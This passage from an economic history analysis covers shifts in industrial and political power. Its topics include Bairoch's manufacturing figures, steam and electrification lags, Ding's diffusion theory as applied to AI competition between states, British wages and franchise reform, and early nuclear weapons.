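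The early figures for Asia are the weakest. Clingingsmith and Williamson found only four attempts to measure directly how far India's workforce moved out of industry in the nineteenth century. One compared an East India Company survey of part of Bihar, from 1809 to 1813, with the 1901 census. The share of people who depended on industry for a living fell from about 22 percent to 9 percent, and most of those who lost their work were women who spun cotton at home. The comparison supports the direction of Bairoch's figures for India but can't confirm their size.

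kwharbaugh doubts that Britain's share doubled between 1830 and 1860, and suspects that Bairoch added Indian output to the British total. This is probably wrong, because India has its own column in the same table. Bairoch's index of manufacturing per person, which Macmillan's *A History of Western Society* reprints, covers only Britain and Ireland, and it also rose steeply over those thirty years, from 25 to 64 (the British level in 1900 is 100).

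### Two relative doubling times

Britain's output was 0.058 times China's in 1750 (1.9 / 32.8) and 1.83 times China's in 1880 (22.9 / 12.5). The relative doubling time is therefore

T = (130 × 0.693) / ln(1.83 / 0.058) = 90.1 / 3.45 ≈ 26 years

The data for 1750 are uncertain, but even a large error in them would change the result only moderately. If the true ratio was twice Bairoch's figure, T would rise to about 33 years, and if it was half, T would fall to about 22.

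The average covers periods of faster and slower change. At the rate of 1750 to 1800, Britain's output relative to China's would have doubled in 43 years. The doubling time fell to 23 years in 1800 to 1830 and 18 years in 1830 to 1860, then rose to 23 years after 1860.

For the United States against Britain, the ratio rose from 0.642 in 1880 to 2.35 in 1913:

T = (33 × 0.693) / ln(2.35 / 0.642) = 22.9 / 1.30 ≈ 18 years

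The fastest change came between 1900 and 1913, when T was about 15 years. Modern History Sourcebook's *Tables Illustrating the Spread of Industrialization* gives a different set of estimates, in which the United States' share of world manufacturing rose from 23.3 percent in 1870 to 35.8 percent in 1913, while Britain's fell from 31.8 to 14.0 percent. On these estimates, the ratio of the US share to Britain's doubled about every 24 years, so a range of 18 to 24 years is safer than the single figure.

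According to the totals that kwharbaugh copies from Kennedy, British industrial output grew by about three quarters between 1880 and 1913, while American output grew more than sixfold. Bairoch's per-person figures imply that about seven tenths of America's gain on Britain came from higher output per person. The rest came from faster population growth, which owed a lot to immigration and little to any particular machine.

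China fared worse than Britain did in its later decline. Chinese manufacturing per person halved between 1750 and 1880, from 8 to 4 on Bairoch's index. Part of Britain's gain therefore reflects the decline of Asian industry, which British machines only partly caused.

### How much of the shift came from new technology

Clingingsmith and Williamson point out that India's share had already fallen from 24.5 to 19.7 percent by 1800, before British factory cloth reached world markets in quantity. They attribute most of this early fall to events in India. As the Mughal empire broke up in the eighteenth century, its successor states took more of the harvest in rent and fought one another, and droughts became more frequent. Grain became more expensive, and employers had to pay spinners and weavers more so that they could eat. Between 1765 and 1810, wages in Indian textiles more than doubled relative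 to the price of cloth. Indian cloth's share of the West African trade fell from 38 percent in the 1730s to 22 percent in the 1780s.

Some historians of India reject this picture of general decline and stress the prosperity of the successor states. But the income gap with Britain seems to have opened early. Broadberry (2010) estimates that Indian income per person fell from over 80 percent of the British level in 1650 to under 15 percent in 1871. Factory competition mattered much more after about 1810, when cheap British yarn and cloth took over India's remaining export markets and then much of its home market.

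Even in Britain, the best-known machine of the period had little to do with the early gains. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. Nicholas Crafts, in *Steam as a general purpose technology* (2004), used growth accounting to estimate how much steam added to British productivity. In simplified form, the method is

Steam's contribution = (s × k) + (w × p)

Here s is the share of national income that goes to owners of steam equipment, k is the yearly growth of that equipment per worker, w is the weight of steam technology in total output, and p is the yearly growth of its productivity. As long as s and w are tiny, even rapid improvements in steam engines add almost nothing to national growth.

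Crafts finds that steam contributed little before 1830 and had its greatest effect about a century after Watt's invention. Early engines burned so much coal that a waterwheel was often cheaper. High-pressure engines, which spread after 1850, got more work out of each tonne and made steam worthwhile in many more mills and on longer sea routes. Before then, Britain's lead in manufacturing grew largely through spinning machines, many of them powered by water.

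Crafts's companion study, *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, compared steam with electricity and computing in the United States. In the 1980s, people had complained that computers were everywhere except in the productivity figures. Crafts found that computing's contribution was already relatively large before 1995, and concluded that the real puzzle was why economists had expected more so soon.

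Electricity had a slow start for a different reason. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion to each machine. The first factories to electrify mostly replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved very little energy, as Ding and Dafoe explain in *Engines of Power* (2021), drawing on the economic historians Paul David and Warren Devine.

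The large gains came when each machine got its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this required a new building or a thorough refit, and few owners would scrap a serviceable factory. David's 1990 paper on the dynamo and the computer dates the surge in American factory productivity to the 1920s, about forty years after the first central power stations opened. Comin and Mestieri's distinction between a technology's arrival and its intensity of use also applies within a single factory.

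### The First Opium War

Britain had wanted more access to Chinese markets for decades. In 1793 its envoy, Lord Macartney, asked the Qianlong emperor to open more ports and grant Britain a small island as a trading base, but the emperor refused. In 1842 Britain gained the right to trade at five ports and took possession of Hong Kong.

British merchants had been selling Indian opium in China, against Chinese law. In 1839 the imperial commissioner Lin Zexu confiscated and destroyed more than 20,000 chests of it near Guangzhou, and Britain sent a fleet. Most of its warships still depended on sails, but it had several steamers, among them the *Nemesis*, an iron ship built in Birkenhead. The *Nemesis* had a shallow enough draft to fight its way up rivers, and steamers could tow the big sailing warships upstream against wind and current. In July 1842 British forces took Zhenjiang, where the Grand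 Canal meets the Yangzi, and so could stop the grain boats that supplied Beijing. In August China signed the Treaty of Nanjing, which required it to pay 21 million silver dollars.

Britain did this well before it overtook China in total output. If the ratio of British to Chinese output grew steadily from 1830 to 1860, Britain was producing about half as much as China when the treaty was signed. But its output per person was far higher, at 25 on Bairoch's index in 1830 against China's 6.

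Industry was only part of Britain's advantage. The opium came from India, and so did many of the soldiers and the saltpetre for gunpowder. The East India Company had won control of Bengal by 1765, before Watt patented his steam engine. Steamers let Britain use its existing naval advantage far inland, where the Chinese government was most vulnerable.

The conversion lag depends on which technology is used as the starting point. Machines did most of Britain's cotton spinning by about 1800, some forty years before the treaty, but steam began to matter for economic growth around 1830, only twelve years before it.

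The United States overtook Britain industrially without a war between them. On Bairoch's figures, it passed Britain in manufacturing in about 1893. In 1901 Britain agreed to the Hay–Pauncefote Treaty, which let the United States build and control a canal across Central America on its own. An 1850 agreement had barred either country from doing so. Britain was also fighting in South Africa and worried about the German navy, so American industry was probably one of several reasons for the concession.

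### Leading sectors or broad diffusion

International relations scholars have long used "leading sectors" to explain shifts in power between states. On this view, a country that pioneers a few fast-growing industries, such as cotton in 1800 or chemicals in 1900, earns near-monopoly profits and uses its lead to overtake its rivals.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues against this in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). In his theory, a general-purpose technology may appear in several countries at about the same time, and for a long while it does little for productivity anywhere. The country that gains most is the one that trains large numbers of ordinary engineers and technicians, because they can fit the technology to one industry after another. Productivity then rises across the whole economy, and over some decades that country pulls ahead, whether or not it invented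 the technology. Ding calls the schools, courses and professional bodies that do the training "skill infrastructure". Drezner, Wei and colleagues debate the book in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2025), a roundtable in the journal *Asia Policy*, and Ding replies.

Britain fits either theory. Ding points to its many mechanics, the mechanics' institutes that gave them evening lectures, and the associations that connected engineers with scientists and entrepreneurs. These helped machinery spread well beyond cotton. A supporter of the older view can reply that cotton was the leading sector and that Britain dominated it. Crafts's dates fit Ding's theory somewhat better, since steam benefited the wider economy only in the middle of the century. But Britain was already gaining quickly on China between 1800 and 1830, when much of the gain came from cotton.

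The contrast between Germany and the United States is a better test. Germany led the world in chemicals, a classic leading sector, and had some of its best scientists. Ding argues that the United States gained more because machine tools and interchangeable parts spread through its factories and many of its industries adopted basic chemical processes. Wright, in *Origins of American Industrial Success*, describes a sudden burst of American machine-tool exports after 1895, and an influx of machine-made American shoes that forced British shoemakers to re-equip. Both fit Ding's argument. But Wright attributes much of American success to the country's abundant minerals, which Ding's theory about engineering skills leaves out.

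Bairoch's figures also fit poorly with Ding's argument. Between 1880 and 1913, manufacturing per person grew about 3.3 times in the United States and about 3.4 times in Germany. Germany's output relative to Britain's doubled in about 21 years, almost as quickly as America's, and by 1913 Germany, like the United States, was manufacturing more than Britain. Total output grew faster in the United States than in Germany, but only because the American population grew faster.

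But Ding's theory concerns productivity across the whole economy, where Germany did less well. Crafts reports in a working paper that the United States overtook Britain in income per person between 1871 and 1913, while Germany only narrowed the gap. Crafts puts Germany ahead of Britain in industrial productivity by 1913, whereas Broadberry (2007) finds the two countries roughly level in manufacturing. On either estimate, Germany's strength had not spread beyond industry, much as Ding would expect. This matters less if power means the capacity to fight a war, because Germany's industry was enough to keep it fighting Britain, France and Russia from 1914, even though its people were poorer than Britain's.

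The disagreement therefore depends partly on what one means by power. Ding's theory better predicts which country becomes the most productive over several decades. The leading-sector view still has some merit when a single industry supplies something that rivals badly need, as German chemical firms did with dyes and drugs before 1914.

### Electricity and armed forces

Ding and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to military power, arguing that general-purpose technologies affect armed forces over a long period, through many small applications and partly through the civilian factories that make weapons. A country with a strong civilian industry in the technology should gain most, because every application draws on the same engineers, suppliers and power stations. They contrast this with a more common view that commercial technologies spread quickly to weaker states and narrow the military gap.

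Their main case is electricity. The key inventions included a practical dynamo in 1871 and the steam turbine generator in 1884. Navies and armies later used electricity for wireless telegraphy, searchlights, submarine motors and aiming guns. It played a notable part in the First World War, more than forty years after the dynamo, and its military uses kept multiplying between the wars.

In 1904, Russian forces pioneered electronic countermeasures, which interfere with an enemy's radio signals. But Russia had a weak electrical industry, and its electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. Ding and Dafoe argue that this weakness kept Russia from making full use of electricity across its forces, even though it had been first with one application.

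A poor and badly governed state might have fallen behind in every technology, so they also compare how Russia and Britain adopted submarines, which they treat as a narrower invention. The comparison is sensible but imperfect, because submarines of the time ran on electric motors under water. Still, a navy could buy a finished submarine from abroad, while a country needed much longer to train enough electrical engineers.

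### The objections to Ding, and what the theory implies for AI

In the roundtable, Daniel Drezner accepts that scholars have paid too much attention to leading sectors, but doubts that the theory is much use in advance. It is easy to call electricity a general-purpose technology now, but a government can't tell what to spread unless it can recognise the next one early. Ding replies that researchers have begun using patents to do so. One method counts how many fields of technology produce patents that use a given technology's vocabulary. This count can show a technology's breadth early, but not whether productivity gains will follow.

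Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen see a risk of circular reasoning. If scholars identify good skill infrastructure by the fact that diffusion happened, they can't then use it to explain diffusion. Ding concedes that the book does not specify which institutions work. These institutions have changed from evening lectures in the first industrial revolution to computer science degrees in the third, and only their function has stayed the same. This is a serious gap because a defender of the theory can find suitable institutions in any country that succeeded.

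Another dispute concerns Japan, which led in consumer electronics in the 1980s but never overtook the United States. Ding's explanation is that computers spread more widely through the American economy. David Kang thinks population is a simpler explanation. He puts Japan's population at about a third of America's, so Japan would have needed three times the output per person to match it. Ding points out that the share was nearer half, since the United States had about 250 million people in 1990. Ding also prefers to measure power much as Beckley does. By that standard Japan was a real challenger, because in the early 1990s its output per person reached about 85 percent of the American level and its total output 71 percent. Kang's point about population still has some force, because population growth contributed much to America's rise before 1913.

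Drezner also complains that the theory leaves out politics. It explains little about who loses when a technology spreads, or why some governments let it spread and others obstruct it. Ding suggests one reason for obstruction. The benefits of broad diffusion go to many people who each gain a little, while backing one industry creates a small group of winners with a strong reason to lobby for it. He leaves the other questions to later research.

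Applied to AI, the theory puts less weight on who has the best model than on who can use good models across hospitals, factories, offices and armies. Ding argued in the book that the United States was better placed than China on this measure because its AI skills were more widely spread, regardless of how many patents and papers China produced. He thinks American governments worry too much about advanced technology leaking to China, and that turning away Chinese students would be self-defeating because many add to America's supply of AI engineers. Ding and Dafoe expect AI's military effects to be broad and slow, and they doubt that a rising power could use it to leap past the United States.

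If AI follows the path of steam and electricity, its main effect on the balance between states is decades away, and today's leader in research may not be the country that benefits. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might break this pattern, because it replaces workers quickly and could drive its own spread. Ding's reply doesn't address this. Countries took decades to train enough engineers for steam and electricity, and AI systems that can do engineering work would shorten that wait. They would have less effect on the other cause of delay in David's account, which was that owners kept their old factories for as long as they were profitable.

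## Industrialisation, workers and the vote in Britain, 1780 to 1884

While British industry was overtaking Asia's, power was also shifting within Britain. Employers gained more control over pay and working conditions within about a generation. The new factory towns got seats in Parliament in 1832, but most working men could not vote until 1867 or later.

### Hand-loom weavers and Luddites

At first, spinning machines made weavers better off. Early in the eighteenth century, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work, and by about 1795 it took 300. Weavers still had to turn this cheap yarn into cloth on hand looms, usually at home, and in the good years some reportedly earned 40 shillings for a four-day week. The trade was easy to learn, and the number of hand-loom weavers in cotton rose from 108,000 in 1788 to 240,000 in 1820 (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024, *Learning from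 Ricardo and Thompson*).

Weavers' average weekly earnings then fell from 20 shillings in 1806 to just over 8 in 1820, while cotton workers in factories earned about 10 shillings throughout. Relative to factory pay, weavers' pay halved about every 11 years. The weekly figures are estimates because employers paid by the piece, and weavers who petitioned Parliament had reason to exaggerate, but witnesses with no sympathy for them described the same decline. A parliamentary committee of 1835 calculated that a weaver's weekly earnings bought an average of 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds around 1820.

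Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the collapse in hand-loom weavers' pay mainly to the power loom, but the dates only partly support this. Piece rates for muslin in Bolton were already falling soon after 1800, yet Britain had only 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820, and the early ones were hardly faster than hand looms. Much of the first fall in pay probably happened because too many people entered a trade that was easy to learn. The power loom then ruled out a recovery, as it was up to 7.5 times as fast as a hand loom by the mid-1820s and at least 100,000 were running by 1833.

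Weavers who worked at home had largely chosen their own hours. Factory owners set the hours, hired mostly women and children, and often agreed with each other not to hire anyone who had left another mill nearby. The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 banned workers from organising to raise their pay, but nobody enforced the law against employers who acted together. In 1808 the House of Commons rejected a minimum wage for weavers.

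In 1811 stocking knitters in Nottinghamshire began to smash knitting frames in the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. The knitting frame had been invented more than two hundred years earlier, and the knitters objected to employers who used it to make shoddy goods at low rates with untrained workers. In 1812 the attacks spread to Yorkshire, where skilled cloth finishers broke machines that did their work, and to Lancashire, where crowds attacked power-loom mills. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital offence, and in January 1813 the authorities in York hanged 17 men. The Luddites won a few brief pay rises but did not stop employers from using the machines.

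Many weavers began to demand the vote. In August 1819 cavalry charged a reform meeting of perhaps 60,000 people in Manchester and killed more than a dozen. The attack became known as the Peterloo massacre.

### Engels' pause

The weavers were an extreme case, but pay also lagged behind output in the economy as a whole. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) estimates that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage (pay adjusted for prices) rose by only 12 percent. Real wages did not grow between 1800 and 1830. The paper's title refers to Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in 1845.

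If pay per worker rises by 12 percent and output per worker by 46 percent, labour's share of income falls to 1.12 / 1.46, or 77 percent, of its starting level. Allen estimates that labour's share was about 60 percent in the late eighteenth century, which implies a fall to about 46 percent. His own estimate for the mid-nineteenth century is around half. Over the same period, capital's share rose from 20 percent to over 40 percent. On these figures, the ratio of capital's share to labour's doubled in roughly 50 years.

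Allen argues that new machinery made capital scarce and therefore profitable. The rate of profit rose from about 10 percent to over 20. Owners saved and invested much of their profit, and by the middle of the century there was enough capital for wages to rise with productivity. Between 1840 and 1900 output per worker grew by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent. Other economists blame the pause on bad harvests, the wars with Napoleon and the Corn Laws, which kept imported grain expensive until 1846. Allen's model reproduces the pause without these, but they could still have made it worse.

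The size of the pause depends on the price index used to adjust wages. The 12 percent figure comes from Charles Feinstein's series. Gregory Clark built a different price index, and Acemoglu and Johnson report that real wages rose by 40 percent between 1770 and 1833 on Clark's series, compared with 21 percent on Feinstein's. Clark also believes that output grew more slowly than most historians think, which would make workers the main winners of the industrial revolution.

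Allen rejects both claims. An index that combines the best parts of Clark's and Feinstein's is close to Feinstein's. Clark's low estimate of growth depends on his high estimate of national income in 1801, which he supports with rents from new leases. These rents were higher than average during wartime inflation, so they probably overstate income in 1801 and understate later growth. Allen also finds that real wages stopped rising for a time even on Clark's index, although the shift of income from labour to capital is smaller.

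Crafts (2022) takes the challenge further in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*. He agrees that output per worker grew faster than what wages could buy, but finds that labour's share of income changed little. Both can be true if what workers bought, mainly food, became more expensive relative to what they made. In that case, living standards stagnated without owners taking a larger share of income. The finding that living standards paused is therefore fairly secure, but the doubling time of 50 years is not, because it relies on Allen's estimates of income shares.

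### Seats for manufacturers and votes for workers

Before 1832, Liverpool was the only large industrial city outside London with its own members of Parliament (MPs). Dunwich, a medieval port that had mostly fallen into the sea, had about 33 voters and two MPs. The Reform Act of 1832 moved seats from such places to the industrial cities and the counties and gave the vote to men in towns who occupied property worth £10 a year.

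Manufacturers and shopkeepers gained much more from the 1832 Reform Act than workers did. *Democratizing from Within* (Basu, Boix and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the share of adult men who could vote rose from 11.8 percent before the act to 17.4 percent after it. In 1846 Parliament repealed the Corn Laws, as manufacturers had long demanded. *The Breakdown of the English Society of Orders* (Ebert, Heldring and colleagues, 2025) finds that titles and surnames explained significantly less about who was rich after the industrial revolution than before it, especially in the areas it affected most.

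Working men had to wait for the vote. The Chartists, a mass movement for universal male suffrage, petitioned Parliament in 1842 and 1848, and both times the government refused and suppressed the unrest. The Reform Act of 1867 raised the share of men with the vote to 33 percent and made workers the majority in every urban constituency. The act of 1884 extended similar terms to the counties, raising the share to about 55 percent.

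Unions followed a similar course. Parliament repealed the Combination Acts in 1824, but courts could still jail strikers for picketing or breaking a contract. In 1871 unions gained secure legal status, and in 1875 Parliament legalised peaceful picketing and ended prison for most breaches of contract. After decades of losing these disputes, workers won both reforms within eight years of getting the vote in the towns.

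### Acemoglu and Robinson on the threat of revolt

If poor voters are likely to tax the rich, it is odd that a rich elite would let them vote. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, answer that the elite did so to avoid something worse. In their model, the poor can revolt only now and then, perhaps in a slump. When they can, the elite may offer them money or the vote. Money costs the elite less, but the poor know that the payments will stop once the danger has passed. Rearranged, the model's equations give the amount by which a promise of money falls short of the vote:

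Shortfall = m × β(1 − q) / (1 − β)

Here m is what a poor person would gain from redistribution in a year, β is the weight people give to next year compared with this one, and q is the chance that revolt is possible in any given year. If β is 0.95 and q is 0.1, the promise is worth less than the vote by about 17 years of payments. When the shortfall is large enough to make revolt more attractive than the promise, the elite has to give the vote and, by assumption, cannot take it back.

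As q approaches 1, the shortfall disappears, because a permanent threat makes the elite keep paying. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, with the strongest labour movement in Europe, got a welfare state in the nineteenth century but full democracy only in 1919. The explanation is ingenious, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because the theory can account both for unrest that leads to reform and for stronger unrest that doesn't.

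For Britain, "Why did the West extend the franchise?" points to the unrest before each reform and to a speech by the prime minister, Earl Grey, who said his principle was "to prevent the necessity for revolution". Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, objects that Grey used "revolution" to mean a wholesale change in the electoral system, such as universal suffrage, which a modest reform would make unnecessary. Osborne's reading fits the rest of the speech better. Speeches are weak evidence of motives anyway, so later researchers have looked at what voters, MPs and investors did.

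### The Swing riots and the election of 1831

From August 1830, farm labourers in much of southern and eastern England burned hayricks, smashed threshing machines and demanded higher pay, often in the name of an invented "Captain Swing". The riots peaked between two general elections. The second, in spring 1831, was in effect a referendum on parliamentary reform.

Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, mapped 2,818 of these riots and counted how many took place within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. They compared the counts with the share of seats won by the Whigs and Radicals, who supported reform, adjusting for how each constituency had voted before. Each additional riot nearby was associated with a reformist share about half a percentage point higher. The Whigs' average share rose from 42.9 percent in 1830 to 56.6 percent in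 1831. The riots account for about half of this rise in the simplest estimate and all of it in some others.

Places near the riots might have been turning to reform for other reasons. The riots had spread along the roads from Sevenoaks in Kent, so Aidt and Franck used travel time from Sevenoaks as an instrument, much as Dittmar used distance from Mainz. Each extra day of travel meant about one riot fewer and 2.6 percentage points less for the reformers. Zhao's warning about distances applies here too, but the check on earlier results is more reassuring than in Dittmar's case, because neither the riots nor the distance predicted the result of the 1830 election, which came before most of the violence.

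The evidence that fear moved voters is therefore good, but it fits the model less well than it first appears, because the labourers who rioted did not get the vote. In November 1831 the *Poor Man's Guardian*, a radical newspaper, compared the government to a rich man who owes twenty people a sovereign each and pays the five strongest in full on condition that they keep the other fifteen away. On this view, the reform worked by separating the middle class from the workers.

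### Petitions, parties and inequality

The reform bill passed its first major vote in the Commons in March 1831 by 302 to 301. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck studied how each MP voted. Petitions and peaceful meetings influenced MPs more than urban riots did, and rural riots had no influence. Most MPs didn't live in their constituencies, which may be why the rural Swing riots affected voters more than MPs. MPs were also more likely to support the bill if their county would gain seats. Aidt and Franck calculate that the bill would have failed without these influences, though with a majority of one, even a minor influence could be decisive.

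Investors were worried in 1832. Dasgupta and Ziblatt (2015), in *How Did Britain Democratize?*, found that British government bond prices were 16.6 percent below their earlier level at the height of the crisis. They found less alarm among investors before the 1867 act and little sign of it before the 1884 act. Bond prices also recovered after the government suppressed the Chartists, so investors seem to have regarded repression as another way to restore order. The threat of revolt therefore can't by itself explain why a government chooses reform over repression.

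The usual alternative explanation for the 1867 reform is party competition. Benjamin Disraeli, who led the Conservatives in the Commons, first helped to defeat a Liberal reform bill and then passed a more radical one, perhaps hoping that the new voters would be grateful. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that the Conservatives lost the next election, and that the act added far more voters in the towns than in the countryside, where the party was strong. They give more weight to the 1866 riots in London's Hyde Park. In *Why did the elites extend the suffrage*, Lizzeri and Persico (2004) propose that part of the elite wanted governments to spend less on favours for particular groups and more on public goods. Crowded industrial towns badly needed such goods, especially sewers and clean water.

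Basu and colleagues examined 300 parliamentary votes on the franchise between 1830 and 1918. From the 1840s onwards, Liberal MPs wanted to give the vote to a share of men more than 50 percentage points larger than Conservatives did. MPs from more unequal constituencies wanted a smaller electorate whatever their party. This conflicts with Acemoglu and Robinson's argument that inequality leads to reform by making revolt more attractive. The estimates that Acemoglu and Robinson cite show inequality rising from 1823 to 1871 and falling by 1901. If these estimates are right, falling inequality could help to explain the reform of 1884 but not those of 1832 or 1867.

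Fear of revolt probably mattered most in 1832, alongside peaceful pressure, and much less by 1884. The theory that governments extended the vote to prevent revolution may explain reform better elsewhere. *Workers of the World, Unite!*, a study of European countries from 1820 to 1938, measures the threat by revolutionary events in neighbouring countries and finds strong support for the theory.

### Acemoglu and Johnson on who gained

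Acemoglu and Johnson argue that higher productivity does not automatically raise wages. Some inventions replace workers in existing tasks, and others create new tasks that need people. Even when demand for labour rises, workers may see little of the gain if they can't organise or vote. In the early nineteenth century, they say, most new machinery replaced workers, who had no legal way to resist. After about 1850, railways and heavy industry created work in design, repair and offices, while unions and the vote gave workers more say. They regard both the technology and the harsh factory regime as choices that could have gone differently.

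The cotton industry supports the first part of the argument. In the 1780s, spinning machines created well-paid work for weavers because weaving still needed people. By the 1820s power looms did the weaving too, which destroyed that work. Political power doesn't explain the difference, since workers had no more of it in the 1780s than in the 1820s.

The evidence that organisation raised wages is weaker. Most historians agree that real wages were growing steadily by the late 1830s, about thirty years before urban workers could vote or unions had a secure legal status. Allen can explain that timing by the growth of capital, without reference to choice or politics. Unions and votes may have mattered more later, since by Allen's estimate labour's share did not return to its late eighteenth-century level until about 1900.

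### Dates for the five stages

| Stage | Mechanised cotton and power within Britain |
|---|---|
| Invention | 1760s for spinning machines; 1785 for the power loom |
| First use | 1771 for a water-powered cotton mill; by 1813 for power looms in numbers |
| Wide use | About 1800 for spinning machines; about 1833 for power looms |
| Change in resources | 1806 to 1820 against hand-loom weavers; about 1800 to 1850 towards owners (disputed); from the late 1830s, rising real wages |
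| Change in who decides | By about 1820 for employers over workers; 1832 to 1846 for manufacturers in Parliament; 1867 to 1884 for working men |

The conversion lag, counted from 1800, was at most 20 years for employers' gains over workers, 32 to 46 years for manufacturers' gains in Parliament, and 67 to 84 years for working men's voting rights. Counting from 1833, when the power loom was spreading, shortens the lag for working men to between 34 and 51 years. That starting date makes no sense for the weavers, because their pay had collapsed before power looms were common.

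## Nuclear weapons, 1938 to 1968

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, fired neutrons at uranium and found traces of barium, an element little more than half as heavy. Within weeks the physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that uranium atoms had split. This process, fission, releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further atoms in a chain reaction. Less than seven years later the United States destroyed most of Hiroshima with one bomb.

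| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1938 | Discovery of fission |
| 1942 | Start of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme |
| July 1945 | First test, in New Mexico |
| August 1945 | Bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| August 1949 | First Soviet test |
| October 1952 | First British test |
| November 1952 | First American hydrogen bomb test |
| February 1960 | First French test |
| October 1964 | First Chinese test |
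| July 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty opens for signature |

### Why the bomb came so quickly

Nuclear technology went from discovery to working capability faster than any earlier technology in this comparison. Michael Faraday discovered electromagnetic induction in 1831, for example, but a practical dynamo took another forty years.

Money is part of the explanation. The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944. It cost between $20 billion and $26 billion in 2014 dollars, according to AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, and about 90 percent of that went on building plants and producing the uranium and plutonium. Nobody knew which production method would work, so the government built plants for several at once. A private investor would have been very unlikely to do this, and the United States probably wouldn't have either without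 a war and the fear that Germany would build a bomb first.

Physics also helped the bomb shift power quickly. Splitting atomic nuclei releases far more energy than any chemical reaction, so even a crude first bomb was much more powerful than the best conventional explosive. According to a comment in the online discussion *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a chain reaction also makes a weak nuclear weapon hard to build. Early steam engines competed with waterwheels for decades, but the bomb had no such period of competition. It also did not need customers or a large trained workforce in other industries, because a handful of bombs was enough to affect the balance of power.

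In 1940 no explosive was even twice as powerful as TNT by weight. By 1945 the best was 4,500 times as powerful, and by 1960 five million times, as Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*. AI Impacts estimates that the jump between 1940 and 1945 equalled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, since it was worth about eleven doublings and each had previously taken more than six centuries. The exact figure means little because the trend rests on a few explosives going back to gunpowder, but leaving gunpowder out or assuming a linear trend still gives more than 3,000 years.

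At first, nuclear weapons hardly improved the cost per unit of explosive power. AI Impacts estimates that an additional early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, against roughly $10,500 for TNT itself. Spreading the whole project's cost over the first nine bombs raises the figure to $111,000 per ton. The comparison is rough, because the TNT price excludes the casing and other parts of a conventional bomb. The United States could already destroy cities with conventional bombs, but this took many aircraft. Some 300 bombers burned much of Tokyo in March 1945, killing perhaps 100,000 people, and after August one aircraft could do damage on that scale.

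### What the United States gained from its monopoly

Japan announced its surrender nine days after Hiroshima. If the bombs caused the surrender, nuclear weapons shifted power faster than any other technology in this comparison. Historians still disagree about whether they did, because the Soviet Union declared war on Japan two days after Hiroshima, which ended Japanese hopes that Moscow would mediate.

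The United States was then the only nuclear power for four years, but its arsenal was small and hard to use. *Tempting Fate*, Avey's study of why states without nuclear weapons confront states that have them, gives the number of American warheads as 2 in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Until mid-1948 only 30 to 35 bombers could carry them, and a crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb. When General Curtis LeMay ordered a simulated attack in late 1948, no crew hit its target. Meanwhile, American planners thought the Red Army could overrun continental Europe in two to six months.

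In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should control all dangerous nuclear activity, with powers of inspection and no veto over punishments. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Under Baruch's plan it would have had to open its territory to inspectors and stop its own programme while the Americans were still armed. The Soviets refused, and the United States could not use its nuclear monopoly to change their minds.

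American objections had just as little effect in Eastern Europe, which the Red Army already occupied. By early 1948 communists controlled the governments of Poland, Hungary, Romania, Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia. Using atomic bombs to free these countries would have killed the people the United States wanted to help.

In June 1948 the Soviet Union blocked the roads, railways and canals to the western sectors of Berlin, hoping to stop the Americans, British and French from creating a West German state. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but the ones he sent could not carry atomic bombs. The western powers supplied the city by air for eleven months. Mainly because of this airlift, the United States got its way, and Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949 without stopping the new state.

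The monopoly looks more useful when judged by what the Soviet Union did not do. In August 1945 Stalin asked for an occupation zone in Japan, but he dropped the idea when Truman refused. Soviet troops left Iran in 1946 after American pressure, and Moscow gave up its demand for a share in controlling the Turkish Straits. During the Berlin blockade, Soviet forces did not shoot down the transport planes. Avey argues that a state without nuclear weapons can challenge one that has them as long as it keeps the danger to its opponent small, so that a nuclear strike would do the opponent more harm than good. The stronger the challenger's army, the more careful it has to be. Soviet caution fits this argument, but Avey concedes that there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders weighed the bomb in their decisions about Berlin. The Soviet Union had also lost more than 20 million people in the war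 and had good reasons to avoid another.

The bomb probably helped the United States protect Western Europe and Japan, but gave it very little that it did not already have.

Other states later took similar risks. Avey counts 16 wars between nuclear and non-nuclear states from 1945 to 2010, and 19 in which neither side had nuclear weapons. Since there are far fewer pairs of states with one nuclear member than with none, the pairs with one fought more often relative to their number. But nuclear states also tend to be great powers with interests in many distant places, which would lead them into more wars even without the bomb.

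### Jervis and mutual vulnerability

By the mid-1960s both superpowers had missiles in underground silos and on submarines. Neither could destroy all of the other's weapons in a surprise attack, so whichever attacked first could expect devastating retaliation. Strategists call this a mutual second-strike capability.

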